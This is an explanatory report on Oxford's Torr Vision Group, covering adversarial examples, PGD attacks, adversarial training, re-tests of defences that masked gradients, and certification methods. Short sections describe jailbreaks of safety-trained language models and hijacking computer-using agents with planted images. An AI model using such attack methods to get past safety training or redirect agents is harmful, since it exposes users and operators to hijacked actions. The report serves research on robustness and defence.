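# Oxford's Torr Vision Group: from certified image classifiers to attacks on vision-language models

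## What is the Torr Vision Group, and what is an adversarial example?

The Torr Vision Group is a research group in the University of Oxford's Department of Engineering Science. Philip Torr, a professor there, leads the group, and Adel Bibi, a senior researcher, leads its work on the safety and security of AI models. For most of its history the group worked on computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images. Its safety research grew out of a weakness in vision systems. Someone can alter a photograph too slightly for a person to notice, and a program that classified the original correctly will misclassify the altered copy. Researchers call the altered copy an adversarial example.

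Since about 2023, the group has looked for the same weakness and related ones in models that take in images and produce text, in programs that operate a computer from screenshots, and in the training that teaches chatbots to refuse harmful requests.

### From Oxford Brookes to AI safety

The Torr Vision Group formed in 2005 at Oxford Brookes University as the Brookes Vision Group and moved to the University of Oxford in 2013. It counts 448 publications and more than 121 former members. It has around 25 to 30 people at a time, according to the University of Oxford's *Computer Vision and Machine Learning*. An older University of Oxford seminar notice describes the group's focus as understanding and reconstructing the world in real time from mobile cameras, such as those on drones, robots and "intelligent glasses".

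Today the group describes its work as AI safety and AI for science. The science work aims to build systems that form hypotheses, run experiments and revise theories with little supervision, and it has little to do with adversarial examples. The safety work covers generative models and agents that use these models to plan and act.

In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation, made Torr one of its first five Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows. He said he aimed to make deep neural networks "more robust and less vulnerable to adversarial interference", giving autonomous vehicles and medical diagnosis as examples, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Philip Torr named by UKRI as one of five Turing AI*. The award was worth £3,063,356, according to the University of Oxford's *Turing AI Fellowships*, and was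 for five years, according to St Catherine's College, Oxford's *Philip Torr wins £3m UKRI research fellowship*.

Bibi joined in October 2020 from King Abdullah University of Science and Technology (KAUST) in Saudi Arabia, where he had just finished a doctorate under Bernard Ghanem and was already publishing on robustness. By April 2024 his interests had widened. The abstract of a talk he gave in Abu Dhabi, MBZUAI's *AI Safety Research* (2024), begins with provable guarantees against worst-case adversaries and then turns to the alignment of language models.

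### Who wrote the papers

This report counts a paper as the group's if Torr or Bibi is an author. That includes a few papers Bibi wrote at KAUST before he moved, and it doesn't show how much of the work other people led. In machine learning, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. For example, ML Anthology's *Bibi, Adel*, an index of 68 of Bibi's publications, lists *Data Dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2022) with Motasem Alfarra first and Ghanem last, both of KAUST, and Bibi and Torr in between.

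Lukas Aichberger, a doctoral student at Johannes Kepler University Linz in Austria, is the first author of the group's 2025 work on hijacking computer-using agents. Yarin Gal, a co-author, belongs to a separate Oxford group, the Applied and Theoretical Machine Learning Group. *Measuring What Matters* (2025), on the validity of language-model benchmarks, has 42 authors, and the last is Adam Mahdi of the Oxford Internet Institute.

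Torr also advised Five AI, a British self-driving company, from 2016 until Bosch bought it in 2022. Five AI's *Published papers* includes work that Torr and Bibi co-wrote, as well as a study by Samyak Jain, Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues of what safety training changes inside a language model. Torr is an author of that study too, but Puneet Dokania is the last author and lists it among his own preprints. Calling such a paper "the Torr group's" is convenient shorthand, but credit for it belongs to several institutions.

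Most of the students who wrote the central papers have left, and Bibi lists where they went. Aleksandar Petrov, who worked on the theory of what prompting can make a language model do, is at Google DeepMind. Francisco Eiras, who studied how further training can damage a model's safety, joined the company DynamoAI. Ameya Prabhu moved to the University of Tübingen, and Botos Csaba to a hedge fund in London. Alasdair Paren, who worked on the agent attacks as a postdoctoral researcher, is now at Chalmers University in Sweden. Cornelius Emde, first author on the group's work on guarantees for language models, has completed his doctorate. An earlier student, Arslan Chaudhry, had gone to DeepMind by the time Bibi's projects began.

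### The grants behind the turn to agents

From 2025 the group received funding specifically for work on language models and agents. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, chose a project by Bibi, Torr and Mahdi as one of 20 to support that year. The project, *The Safety of Operating Systems AI Agents: Formulations, Evaluations, and Certification*, takes the idea of certification from the group's earlier work on image classifiers. The institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* gives a limit of £200,000 per project but no individual sums. Bibi puts his at about $250,000, which was close to the limit at the exchange rate of the time. In the Oxford Robotics Institute's *Oxford researchers help shape new UK strategy for AI resilience*, he said the motive was that companies already use agents at scale to send emails, make banking transactions and book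 travel, and someone has to work out how such systems can be attacked and defended.

In December 2025 Bibi announced a further grant of about $260,000 from Coefficient Giving, a US philanthropic funder. It supports research until June 2027 into whether image attacks work on models they were not built for. In the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded funding to investigate hidden attacks on AI systems*, Paren says that for now they mostly do not, and that the team wants to know whether this is "a limitation of current attack techniques or something more fundamental". A significant part of the money pays for access to commercial frontier models.

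The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers secure major international funding for AI safety and cybersecurity* describes two more awards. Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme, is giving Oxford €582,000 over three years as its share of GENESIS-AI, a consortium of 18 partners that includes Siemens, Airbus and Bosch. The project mainly uses AI to defend critical infrastructure against cyberattacks, so only part of it concerns the weaknesses of AI models. KAUST is funding a 36-month collaboration between Bibi and his former supervisor Ghanem on the safety of agents, but the university did not publish the amount. The published sums are all much smaller than Torr's 2021 fellowship, so funding for the turn to agents has been fairly modest.

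### How ten thousand tiny changes add up

To a computer, an image is a list of numbers. A greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 10,000 numbers, each between 0 for black and 1 for white. Image files usually divide that range into 255 steps, so one step is 1/255, or about 0.004.

A linear classifier, about the simplest kind there is, multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant:

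score(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀ + b

Suppose a positive score means "cat" and a negative score means "dog". Every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and our picture scores +2, well above the cutoff for "cat".

Turning a single pixel from pure black to pure white changes the score by only 0.01. But an attacker who knows the weights can darken every pixel that has a positive weight and brighten every pixel that has a negative one, so that all 10,000 changes lower the score. If each pixel moves by 6 steps out of 255, about 0.0235, each change lowers the score by 0.000235, and together they lower it by 2.35. The score drops to −0.35, and the classifier labels the cat a dog. (This assumes that no pixel starts too close to black or white to move the full 6 steps.) With 5 steps, the total drop is 1.96 and the score ends at +0.04, so the label is still cat.

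Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If a coin toss decides whether each pixel goes up or down by 6 steps, the changes mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by about 0.02. The drop of 2 that the attacker needs would be 85 standard deviations from the average. This is why a classifier can handle grainy photographs well and still fail on a carefully altered image. Images with more pixels are easier to attack. If a 200 by 200 picture had the same score and the same size of weights, its classification would flip at a quarter of the change per pixel, because four times as many pixels contribute.

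The list of changes is the adversarial perturbation, usually written δ. Researchers measure its size with a norm, a rule that turns a list of numbers into a single number. The maximum norm (ℓ∞) is the largest change to any one pixel, here 6/255. The Euclidean norm (ℓ2) is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, like ordinary distance. The choice of norm matters because perturbations of the same size under one norm can have very different effects on the score. Turning four pixels from black to white has a Euclidean norm of 2, and so does changing all 10,000 pixels by 0.02, but in our example the first can shift the score by at most 0.04, while the second can shift it by 2.

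The perturbation budget, written ε (epsilon), is the largest norm the attacker's perturbation may have. A budget of 16/255 in the maximum norm means no colour value moves by more than 16 of its 255 steps, about 6 percent of the range. The budget is an imperfect stand-in for "too small to notice". Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can change many values by far more than 16 steps, yet hardly anyone would notice.

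The linear example also yields a certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that no input in a stated set can change a model's output in a stated way. A perturbation of maximum norm ε can move the score by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 100ε here. The picture scores 2, so no perturbation with ε below 0.02 can flip its classification. This rules out every perturbation within 5/255, including those nobody has tried. No such simple calculation exists for a deep neural network. One alternative is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input, takes the majority vote, and gives a certificate that holds with high probability.

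### Attacking a deep network

In a linear classifier, the weights determine which way an attacker should push each pixel, and that direction is the same for every image. In a deep network, the direction differs between images and changes as the attacker alters an image. The attacker therefore uses the gradient, which measures how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. Developers adjust the weights during training to reduce the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to increase the loss.

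The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). In the maximum norm, one round looks like this:

new x = Π( x + α · sign(∇L(x)) )

Here ∇L(x) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, α is the step size, and Π is the projection, which pulls the result back inside the budget. Suppose a pixel starts at level 120 and the budget is 6 levels. If the updates carry it to 129, the projection puts it back to 126. The attacker then computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats the process many times. (The name "descent" comes from minimizing a loss, although this version increases it.) On the linear classifier, a single large enough step finds the worst case, since the gradient never changes. On a deep network, PGD can get stuck. A successful attack proves that the model is vulnerable on that input, but a better search might succeed where PGD fails, so accuracy under PGD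 can overestimate robustness. Developers also use PGD for defence through adversarial training, in which they train a model on perturbed inputs so that it learns to resist them.

PGD as described is a white-box attack, meaning one that has full access to the model's weights and gradients. Anyone can run such an attack on a model whose weights are public, but the most widely used commercial models are available only through an interface that returns just their answers.

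An untargeted attack succeeds if it causes any wrong output, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific output chosen by the attacker. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) defines both for CLIP, a model that maps pictures and captions to vectors in a shared space, so that a photograph lands near its description. The untargeted attacker looks for a perturbation within the budget that makes the altered picture's vector as dissimilar as possible from the original's. The targeted attacker looks for one that makes it as similar as possible to the vector of a chosen text. Targeted attacks are normally harder because only one of the many possible wrong outputs counts as success.

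An attack transfers if it also works somewhere other than where the attacker built it. Transfer between models means that a perturbation computed on one model also fools another, which is what an attacker without access to a commercial model's weights would need. Transfer between prompts means that an altered image still works when the user asks a different question about it. Transfer between images means that the same pattern of changes works when added to a different picture. An attack may transfer in one of these ways and fail completely in another, so it is not very informative to say that an attack "transfers" without specifying how.

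### Models that produce text

A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text. Typically, an image encoder, often one from CLIP, turns the picture into a series of vectors, an adapter converts these into the form the language model uses for words, and the language model writes its answer piece by piece. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient of a chosen answer's probability with respect to the pixels, then run PGD much as on a classifier. Text is harder to attack this way because words have no equivalent of changing a pixel by one step out of 255. A computer-using agent is a vision-language model that reads screenshots and issues clicks, keystrokes or code, so a wrong output can become an action. Some papers call it an "OS agent", after the operating system it controls.

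Language models can also fail in a way that image classifiers never did. After learning from huge amounts of text, a model usually goes through safety training, which some papers call "safety fine-tuning", to teach it to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that makes the model comply with such a request anyway. It can be an adversarial perturbation of an image or a long, conspicuous piece of text. No norm limits the text, because the person typing it usually wants the harmful answer and has nobody to hide the change from. When an agent is hijacked, however, the user is the victim of a stranger who planted the image, so it matters that the image looks ordinary.

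Success is also harder to define for a jailbreak than for an attack on an image classifier. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that count as successful under a stated criterion. For an image classifier, the criterion can simply be whether the label is wrong. For a jailbreak, someone has to decide whether an answer is really harmful or only sounds cooperative. Researchers with thousands of answers to grade often use a judge model, a second model that labels each answer automatically, so the success rate then depends on the judge as well as the attack.

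## How did the group attack and train image models?

Most of the group's research on adversarial examples in image models dates from 2017 to 2022. The models were small by today's standards, but the work still matters because several of the defences it covers, including one by the group itself, looked strong under one attack and failed under another.

### Attacking every pixel at once

A semantic segmentation model labels every pixel of a picture, for example as road, pedestrian or sky, which makes it useful for self-driving cars. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) ran what they believed was the first rigorous test of attacks on such models. They attacked eight architectures on two datasets: Pascal VOC, which contains internet photographs labeled with 21 classes, and Cityscapes, which contains street scenes filmed from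 cars and labeled with 19 classes.

The standard score for segmentation is intersection over union (IoU). For each class, it divides the area where the model's labels and the correct labels overlap by the area that either of them covers. Arnab and colleagues reported how much of each model's normal IoU remained under attack, as a percentage, so 100% means the attack didn't lower the score.

Networks with residual connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, were more robust than networks built on VGG, an older design without them. Size mattered surprisingly little: E-Net, a 1.5-megabyte residual network meant for small devices, was often about as robust as Dilated-Net, which has 341 times as many parameters. Accuracy on unaltered images was also an imperfect guide to robustness. PSPNet had the best score on unaltered Pascal VOC images, but a version of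 Deeplab v2 beat it at every attack strength. None of the models was robust in absolute terms. All of them lost at least 9% of their score when the attack could change colour values by at most a quarter of one step, a change so small that rounding to whole colour values usually erases it.

The Deeplab version that best resisted attacks processes each picture at 50%, 75% and 100% of its size and keeps the most confident prediction for each pixel. Arnab and colleagues suspected that this explained its resistance, so they tested whether perturbations transfer between scales. With perturbations limited to 8/255, one computed at full size cut the network's score at that size to 15.5% of normal, but the network kept 96.9% when it processed the same altered picture at half size. A perturbation computed at half size did no measurable damage at full size.

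But this protection depended on the attacker's choice of scale. A perturbation computed on all three sizes together left the network with 16.8% to 21.5% of its score at every size. This perturbation transferred much less well between models. Two versions of another network, FCN8, kept 74% and 79% of their scores.

Filters also lost most of their protection when the attack took them into account. Recompressing the altered picture as a JPEG before the network processed it raised Deeplab's IoU under attack from 15.5% to 47.7%, and blurring it raised IoU to 43.5%. Both filters had a random strength, and JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so this looked like a promising defence. Arnab and colleagues then attacked again, averaging the gradient over many random filters and treating JPEG compression as if it changed nothing when computing it. IoU fell to 19.7% with JPEG and 18.4% with blurring.

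They found a subtler version of the problem in models that end with a conditional random field, a stage that smooths the output by encouraging neighbouring pixels to take the same label. These models resisted untargeted attacks better, but more smoothing did not make them more robust. The extra stage raised the model's average confidence from 95.2% to 99.1%, and a very confident model has a small loss and therefore a weak gradient for the attacker to follow. Perturbations computed on the network without the extra stage fooled the full model better than those computed on the full model itself. Researchers call this effect gradient masking, which means that the model is still vulnerable but its gradient no longer leads the attacker to the vulnerability.

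*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) still cites the earlier finding about the advantage of residual networks over VGG. It also cites a later study by Jindong Gu, Torr and others, which found that attacks transfer less readily between segmentation models than between classifiers. The same study proposed a way to make attacks transfer better, so segmentation models are not safe from attackers who lack their weights.

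### Why segmentation needs longer attacks

With perturbations limited to 8/255, the iterative attacks of Arnab and colleagues took about ten steps. Ten steps are enough to defeat an ordinary segmentation model, but testing with so few can badly overestimate the robustness of a model trained on perturbed images. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) showed this with a PSPNet trained this way on Cityscapes, whose IoU fell from 71.3% on clean images to 28.8% after ten steps of PGD and 3.95% after 100.

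Their explanation starts from the loss, which PGD averages over all pixels. Pixels that the model already labels wrongly have the largest losses, so they dominate the gradient, and the attack spends most of its effort making wrong pixels even more wrong. SegPGD, on which Torr was the last author, splits the loss in two:

L = (1 − λ) · (loss on pixels still correct) + λ · (loss on pixels already wrong)

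The weight λ starts at zero, so the attack first concentrates on pixels it has not yet flipped. λ then rises towards one half, where flipped and unflipped pixels count equally. Leaving λ at zero works badly because flipped pixels can flip back when they have no weight.

Gu and colleagues also used SegPGD to produce training images. On Cityscapes, with three attack steps per training image, this raised the PSPNet's IoU under 100 steps of PGD from 3.95% to 13.04%, the improvement they emphasise. With seven steps, ordinary PGD training reached 22.8% and SegPGD training 23.1%, so SegPGD mostly made up for having too few steps. On Pascal VOC, SegPGD training still gained 2.3 points with seven steps.

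### Adversarial training and its cheap version

Adversarial training is a contest between two optimizations:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In the inner problem, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ within the budget ε that maximizes the loss L for each image x with correct label y. In the outer problem, the developer looks for weights θ that keep this worst-case loss small. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate the solution with PGD.

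Training with PGD is slow because each PGD step needs a forward and a backward pass through the network. Updating the weights needs another pair, so training with ten-step PGD takes 11 pairs of passes for each batch of images, compared with one for ordinary training.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step that uses the full perturbation budget ε, δ = ε · sign(∇L), so each training update needs only two pairs of forward and backward passes. For a deep network, the single step works only if the loss is nearly linear within that budget.

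Training can destroy that condition. Eric Wong, Leslie Rice and Zico Kolter showed in 2020 that a network trained with FGSM may become steadily more robust and then, within a few updates, lose all its robustness to PGD. They called this catastrophic overfitting. The network still classifies FGSM images correctly, often better than before, so a developer who checks only with FGSM would think training was going well. But the loss around each image has become sharply curved, so a single straight step no longer produces an image that fools the network.

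de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, give a clear example using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. With a budget of 6/255, a network trained with FGSM classified 56.3% of images correctly under a strong PGD attack. With a budget of 8/255, it classified none correctly, although its accuracy on clean images was 86.4%.

### More noise and no clipping

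Wong and colleagues had proposed fixing this by starting the single step from a random point inside the budget and clipping the result to the budget, as PGD does. This worked at a budget of 8/255 but collapsed at 10/255. Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion then proposed GradAlign, which penalizes the network when its loss becomes too curved. It prevented the collapse at larger budgets but tripled the computation needed for FGSM training.

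The method of de Jorge and colleagues, Noise-FGSM or N-FGSM, uses more noise and drops the clipping:

x_train = x + η + ε · sign(∇L(x + η)), with each entry of η drawn uniformly from −2ε to 2ε

With a budget of 8 colour steps, the noise moves each value by up to 16 steps, and the attack then moves it by another 8. A training image can therefore differ from the original by 24 steps in some pixels, although the tests still allow only 8. De Jorge and colleagues justify this by treating the noise as variation in the training data, like cropping or flipping a picture, and applying the budget only to the attack that follows. Clipping the total change to 8 steps would remove much of the attack's step and leave something closer to plain noise.

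The table shows their CIFAR-10 results as percentages of images classified correctly. The attack is PGD with 50 steps and ten random restarts.

| Training method | Cost relative to FGSM | Clean images, trained at 8/255 | Under attack at 8/255 | Under attack at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 86.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| FGSM with random start | 1 | 84.1 | 46.1 | 0.0 |
| N-FGSM | 1 | 80.6 | 48.1 | 27.7 |
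| GradAlign | 3 | 81.9 | 48.1 | 26.6 |
| Ten-step PGD | 5.5 | 80.7 | 51.3 | 32.2 |

N-FGSM matches GradAlign with a third of the compute, but multi-step training is still better, by about 3 points at 8/255 and 4.5 points at 16/255. De Jorge and colleagues say ten-step PGD takes ten times as much compute, which is true of the attack alone. The table lists 5.5 because it also counts the weight update, which makes the ratio 11 pairs of forward and backward passes to two.

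The accuracy figures also depend on the attack used to measure them. Under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four strong attacks, N-FGSM's accuracy at 16/255 was 19.0%, compared with 27.7% under PGD. GradAlign's accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the comparison between the two methods is still valid, but PGD had made both look more robust than they were.

The reason the noise helps is less clear. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had suggested that a random start works by making the perturbation shorter on average, which keeps the loss closer to linear. N-FGSM is strong evidence against this, because the average squared length of its perturbations is 7/3 times that of FGSM perturbations. Larger perturbations alone don't explain its success either, because lengthening the FGSM step without adding noise still led to collapse. De Jorge and colleagues found that the loss stayed smooth after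 N-FGSM training, which is consistent with the noise discouraging curvature but doesn't show how it does so. Some settings also needed more than the default amount of noise, such as a larger network at 16/255.

### Causing the collapse on purpose

In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), including Bibi and Torr, looked for the cause of the collapse in the training data. They added a faint pattern to every CIFAR-10 picture, with one pattern for all the cats, another for all the dogs, and so on for each class. A network could then classify the pictures perfectly from the patterns alone. They controlled the strength of the pattern, β, which is the amount it changes each pixel.

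They trained networks with FGSM at perturbation budgets of 4/255 and 6/255, at which training on the original images does not collapse. When the added pattern was much weaker than the budget, the network ignored it and trained normally. When the pattern was much stronger, no permitted perturbation could erase it, so the network could rely on it and robustness was high. When the pattern's strength, β, was close to the budget, training collapsed and accuracy under PGD attacks fell to zero.

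In that middle range, the pattern is enough to classify clean pictures but not attacked ones, so a robust network has to combine it with the picture's real content. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested what the networks had learned by giving them pictures with the pattern of the wrong class. A network trained with PGD used both the pattern and the real content. A network trained with FGSM did the same at first, but after the collapse it relied on the pattern alone.

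They explain the collapse as a shortcut. Combining the two kinds of information makes the loss more curved. PGD training limits this curvature, but FGSM training does not, and its final curvature was about 100 times as high. Once the curvature is high enough to make FGSM ineffective, training no longer rewards robustness, and the network falls back on the easy pattern. As a check, they removed from each picture whatever overlapped with the planted patterns, so that there was nothing to combine. Curvature stayed low, and no setting produced a collapse.

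The evidence is good for the planted patterns but weaker for ordinary data. Curvature also rises sharply when FGSM training collapses on unmodified CIFAR-10, which fits the explanation but doesn't prove that the cause is the same. Removing fine detail from the original pictures prevented the collapse at 8/255, raising accuracy under attack from zero to 47.0%, but had no effect at 16/255. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues acknowledge that the full set of features behind the collapse must be more complex. They also found that N-FGSM needed stronger settings on some of the planted data, so it does not prevent the collapse in every case.

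On larger pictures from ImageNet, the collapsed networks resisted both FGSM and PGD, the attack usually used to detect a collapse. Only AutoAttack showed that they were not robust.

### The anti-adversary layer

Adversarial training is expensive and usually lowers accuracy on clean images. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021), in *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, proposed a defence that needs no training at all. Bibi, Torr and Ghanem were among the authors. Their method adds a layer in front of the classifier that changes each picture in the opposite direction to an attack:

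g(x) = f(x + γ), where γ makes the loss L(f(x + γ), ŷ) small and ŷ is the label f gives to x

The layer gets the label that the classifier f predicts, changes the image with two gradient steps that increase f's confidence in that label, and passes the changed image back to f. Accuracy on clean images hardly changes, because the layer reinforces f's original prediction.

Under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, the strongest of the five base models, which already had adversarial training, classified 60.53% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without the layer and 79.21% with it in front. The other four models also gained between 18 and 21 points. Alfarra and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, one well-known attack needs more queries to fool the defended model. This proof is not a certificate, so successful perturbations may still exist.

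They also described how to get round the layer. An attacker can ignore it and find a perturbation that makes f call a cat a dog. The layer then takes "dog" as its label and pushes the picture further towards dog, so the defended model fails too. If every perturbation that fools f also fools the defended model, the defended model can't be more robust than f in the worst case, yet they concluded that it is at least as robust. AutoAttack had already reduced f to 60.53%, so the defended model's score of 79.21% could only mean that AutoAttack was missing perturbations that worked.

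Croce, Gowal and colleagues confirmed this in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022). They re-tested nine defences that do extra optimization for each input at test time, including the anti-adversary layer, and chose attacks to suit each one. Against the layer, they tried an attack that uses only the model's final label and, separately, transferred perturbations from the undefended model to the defended one.

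| Attack at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 | Base model | With anti-adversary layer |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack (Alfarra and colleagues) | 60.5% | 79.2% |
| Label-only attack (Croce and colleagues) | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Transfer from the base model (Croce and colleagues) | 63.7% | 63.7% |

The figures can be compared only within a row, because the attacks differ in strength. The layer made no difference in either of the new tests. Croce and colleagues attribute the original gain to gradient masking. The layer makes the classifier confident almost everywhere, which flattens the loss and leaves little gradient for gradient-based attacks to use. Arnab and colleagues had found the same effect of high confidence four years earlier and had overcome it in the same way, by computing perturbations on the model without the extra stage.

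Alfarra and colleagues had partly answered this objection in advance. They called an attacker who knows everything about the defence "the least realistic setting" and pointed out that commercial services often reveal only a model's outputs. Their layer helped against attacks that use only the model's confidence scores, raising accuracy under one of them from 66.2% to 80.7%. But the label-only attack, which needs even less information, removed the gain completely. Alfarra and colleagues had also tried label-only attacks, on 100 images, and measured about 86% accuracy both with and without the layer. Croce and colleagues suspected that Alfarra's team had used the attack incorrectly or stopped it too soon. Alfarra and colleagues also called the extra computation marginal, but Croce and colleagues measured an eightfold increase in running time.

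### Testing a defence with attackers who know it

The other eight defences did no better overall, and some did much worse. One had a reported accuracy of 51.0% under attack, which fell to 3.7%, and it took 518 times as long to run as the model it protected. Another's accuracy fell from 69.7% to 33.7%, but it still provided some protection, since its base model scored zero. Four of the nine defences made an already robust model slightly weaker.

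Some of the inflated figures came from a mistake in using AutoAttack, which returns the original image when its attack fails. Researchers ran it on a robust base model and fed the results to their defended model, so they were testing mostly on clean images. One defence scored 60.9% this way. When Croce and colleagues transferred the strongest perturbation found for each image, even if it had not fooled the base model, accuracy was 52.2%, slightly below the base model's own 53.9%.

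These re-tests follow the principle of adaptive evaluation, under which testers should design their attacks with full knowledge of how the defence works. Arnab and colleagues had already argued for this in 2017, citing Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everything except the key is public. Adaptive evaluation applies equally to defences for language models.

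To put the principle into practice, Croce and colleagues advised testers to start with perturbations that fool the undefended model, since a defence that can't stop those adds nothing. Testers should then try attacks that use only the model's outputs, attack the complete defence directly, and average over any randomness in it. If part of the defence has no usable gradient, they should replace that part with an approximation, as Arnab and colleagues did with JPEG compression. No fixed set of attacks is enough, because an attack that works against one defence may do little against another. The most effective attack varied across the nine defences, but the techniques behind it came from earlier published work, so the original developers could have run much the same tests.

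## How can an image classifier be proved stable, and did the group's certificates hold?

The re-tests by Croce and colleagues showed that a classifier can survive one attack and fail under another, so proving it stable requires a certificate. The group has worked on two methods for producing one. Branch and bound gives an exact answer, but only for small networks. Randomized smoothing works for networks of any size, but it certifies a noisy version of the classifier rather than the classifier itself. The proof behind the group's main extensions of randomized smoothing had a gap, and other researchers dispute the value of the repair.

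### Checking a network piece by piece

Most image classifiers consist mainly of linear operations and ReLU units. A ReLU unit is on when its input is positive, and passes that input along. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is a linear function, like the cat-and-dog classifier described earlier, and its worst case is easy to find. The pattern changes from one region of possible images to the next, which makes the network piecewise linear. A network with 300 ReLU units has up to 2³⁰⁰ patterns, too many to check one at a time.

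Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, showed that several existing methods for this problem were special cases of branch and bound, a standard technique in optimization. Torr and M. Pawan Kumar, also of Oxford, were among the authors. The method looks for the smallest margin over all images within the attacker's budget:

margin(x) = score of the correct label − highest score of any other label

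If the smallest margin is positive, no adversarial example exists within the budget. If it is negative, the image that produces it is an adversarial example.

Computing the smallest margin directly is too hard, so the algorithm finds upper and lower bounds on it. Any image it tries gives an upper bound, because the minimum can't be higher than a value the network reaches. For a lower bound, the algorithm replaces each ReLU with looser linear constraints and solves the resulting linear program, which standard software handles well. The looser problem allows every value the real network can produce and some that it can't, so its minimum is never higher than the true one.

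If the lower bound is above zero, the proof is complete. Otherwise the algorithm splits the problem in two and computes new bounds for each part. It splits either by halving the range of one input or by treating the on and off cases of one ReLU separately. It discards any part whose lower bound is above zero and keeps splitting the rest.

A small example from Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, a longer version of the same work, shows how splitting helps. The network has two inputs, each between −2 and 2, and two ReLU units:

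a = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), b = max(−x₁ − x₂, 0), y = −a − b

The task is to prove that y is always above −5. Each unit can reach 4, so bounding them separately gives only y ≥ −8, which isn't enough. Now split on the first unit. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, b is zero and y is at least −4. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, a is zero and y is again at least −4. Both bounds are above −5, so the property holds. (A linear program that considers both units together also gives −4, without any split. Tighter bounds save splitting but take longer to compute.)

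The original study's main test used 188 properties of an aircraft collision-avoidance system, whose neural networks have five inputs and six layers of 50 units. Reluplex, the best earlier method, settled 79.26% of the properties with a two-hour limit on each. The best method of Bunel and colleagues settled 98.40% with a one-hour limit and matched Reluplex's success rate in about a hundredth of the time.

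Some of the speed-up may come from software, since Reluplex used a potentially slower linear programming solver. But two changes to the algorithm clearly helped. The first was to recompute all the bounds after every split. Each step then took about 1.8 seconds, compared with 0.3 for Reluplex, but the method needed far fewer steps. The second was to quickly estimate the benefit of each possible split before choosing one, which reduced the number of steps by another factor of ten.

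The winning method did badly on images. The longer study tested two networks that recognise handwritten digits from 784 pixels. Estimating the benefit of splitting each input takes little computation with five inputs but a lot with 784, and the method fell well behind a general-purpose optimization program even on easy properties. Bunel and colleagues replaced it with a rule that scores every ReLU unit in one backward pass through the network, with looser bounds. The new version did best overall on both networks, although the general-purpose program was slightly ahead on the hardest properties of the smaller one.

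Network size was still the obstacle. A single linear program took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network, which has 1,226 ReLU units, and more than two seconds on the larger one, which has 4,804. An ImageNet classifier has millions of these units. Bunel and colleagues concluded that verifying networks of practical size would require a faster solver designed for neural networks, and rules that choose splits quickly and stay reliable throughout a long proof.

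### A guarantee from noisy copies

Randomized smoothing ignores the network's inner workings. It uses only the classifier's answers, so it works with any classifier without modification, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the standard version in 2019. This version adds noise from a normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, to every colour value of an image x. The smoothed classifier g returns the label that the original classifier f gives most often:

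g(x) = the label y that maximizes P[ f(x + z) = y ], where z ~ N(0, σ²I)

Suppose the most common label is "cat", with probability p_A of at least one half. Then g also answers "cat" for every perturbation whose Euclidean norm is below

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function (CDF). Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the intuition that a small change to x can alter f's answer completely but barely shifts the cloud of noisy images around x, so it can't change the vote much.

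The proof assumes the worst classifier f that is consistent with the vote, which shows only that f labels a share p_A of the noisy copies of x "cat". If an attacker adds a perturbation δ of length d to the image, the whole cloud of noisy copies shifts by δ. The worst f mislabels points that are rare in the original cloud but common in the shifted one.

When two normal clouds have equal width, the ratio of a point's density in the shifted cloud to its density in the original depends only on u, the point's position along the direction of δ, and rises with u. The worst f therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with "cat" as its answer on the near side and a wrong answer on the far side.

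This leaves a problem in one dimension. For "cat" to have probability p_A before the shift, the boundary must be at u = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). After the shift, the probability of "cat" is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ )

This stays above one half while d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A), the certified radius. Every other classifier consistent with the vote does at least as well, so the guarantee holds for any f.

For example, if σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or about 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.3 could lower the vote for "cat" from 90% to 75% at worst. The vote could fall to 50% only if the perturbation's length reached 0.64.

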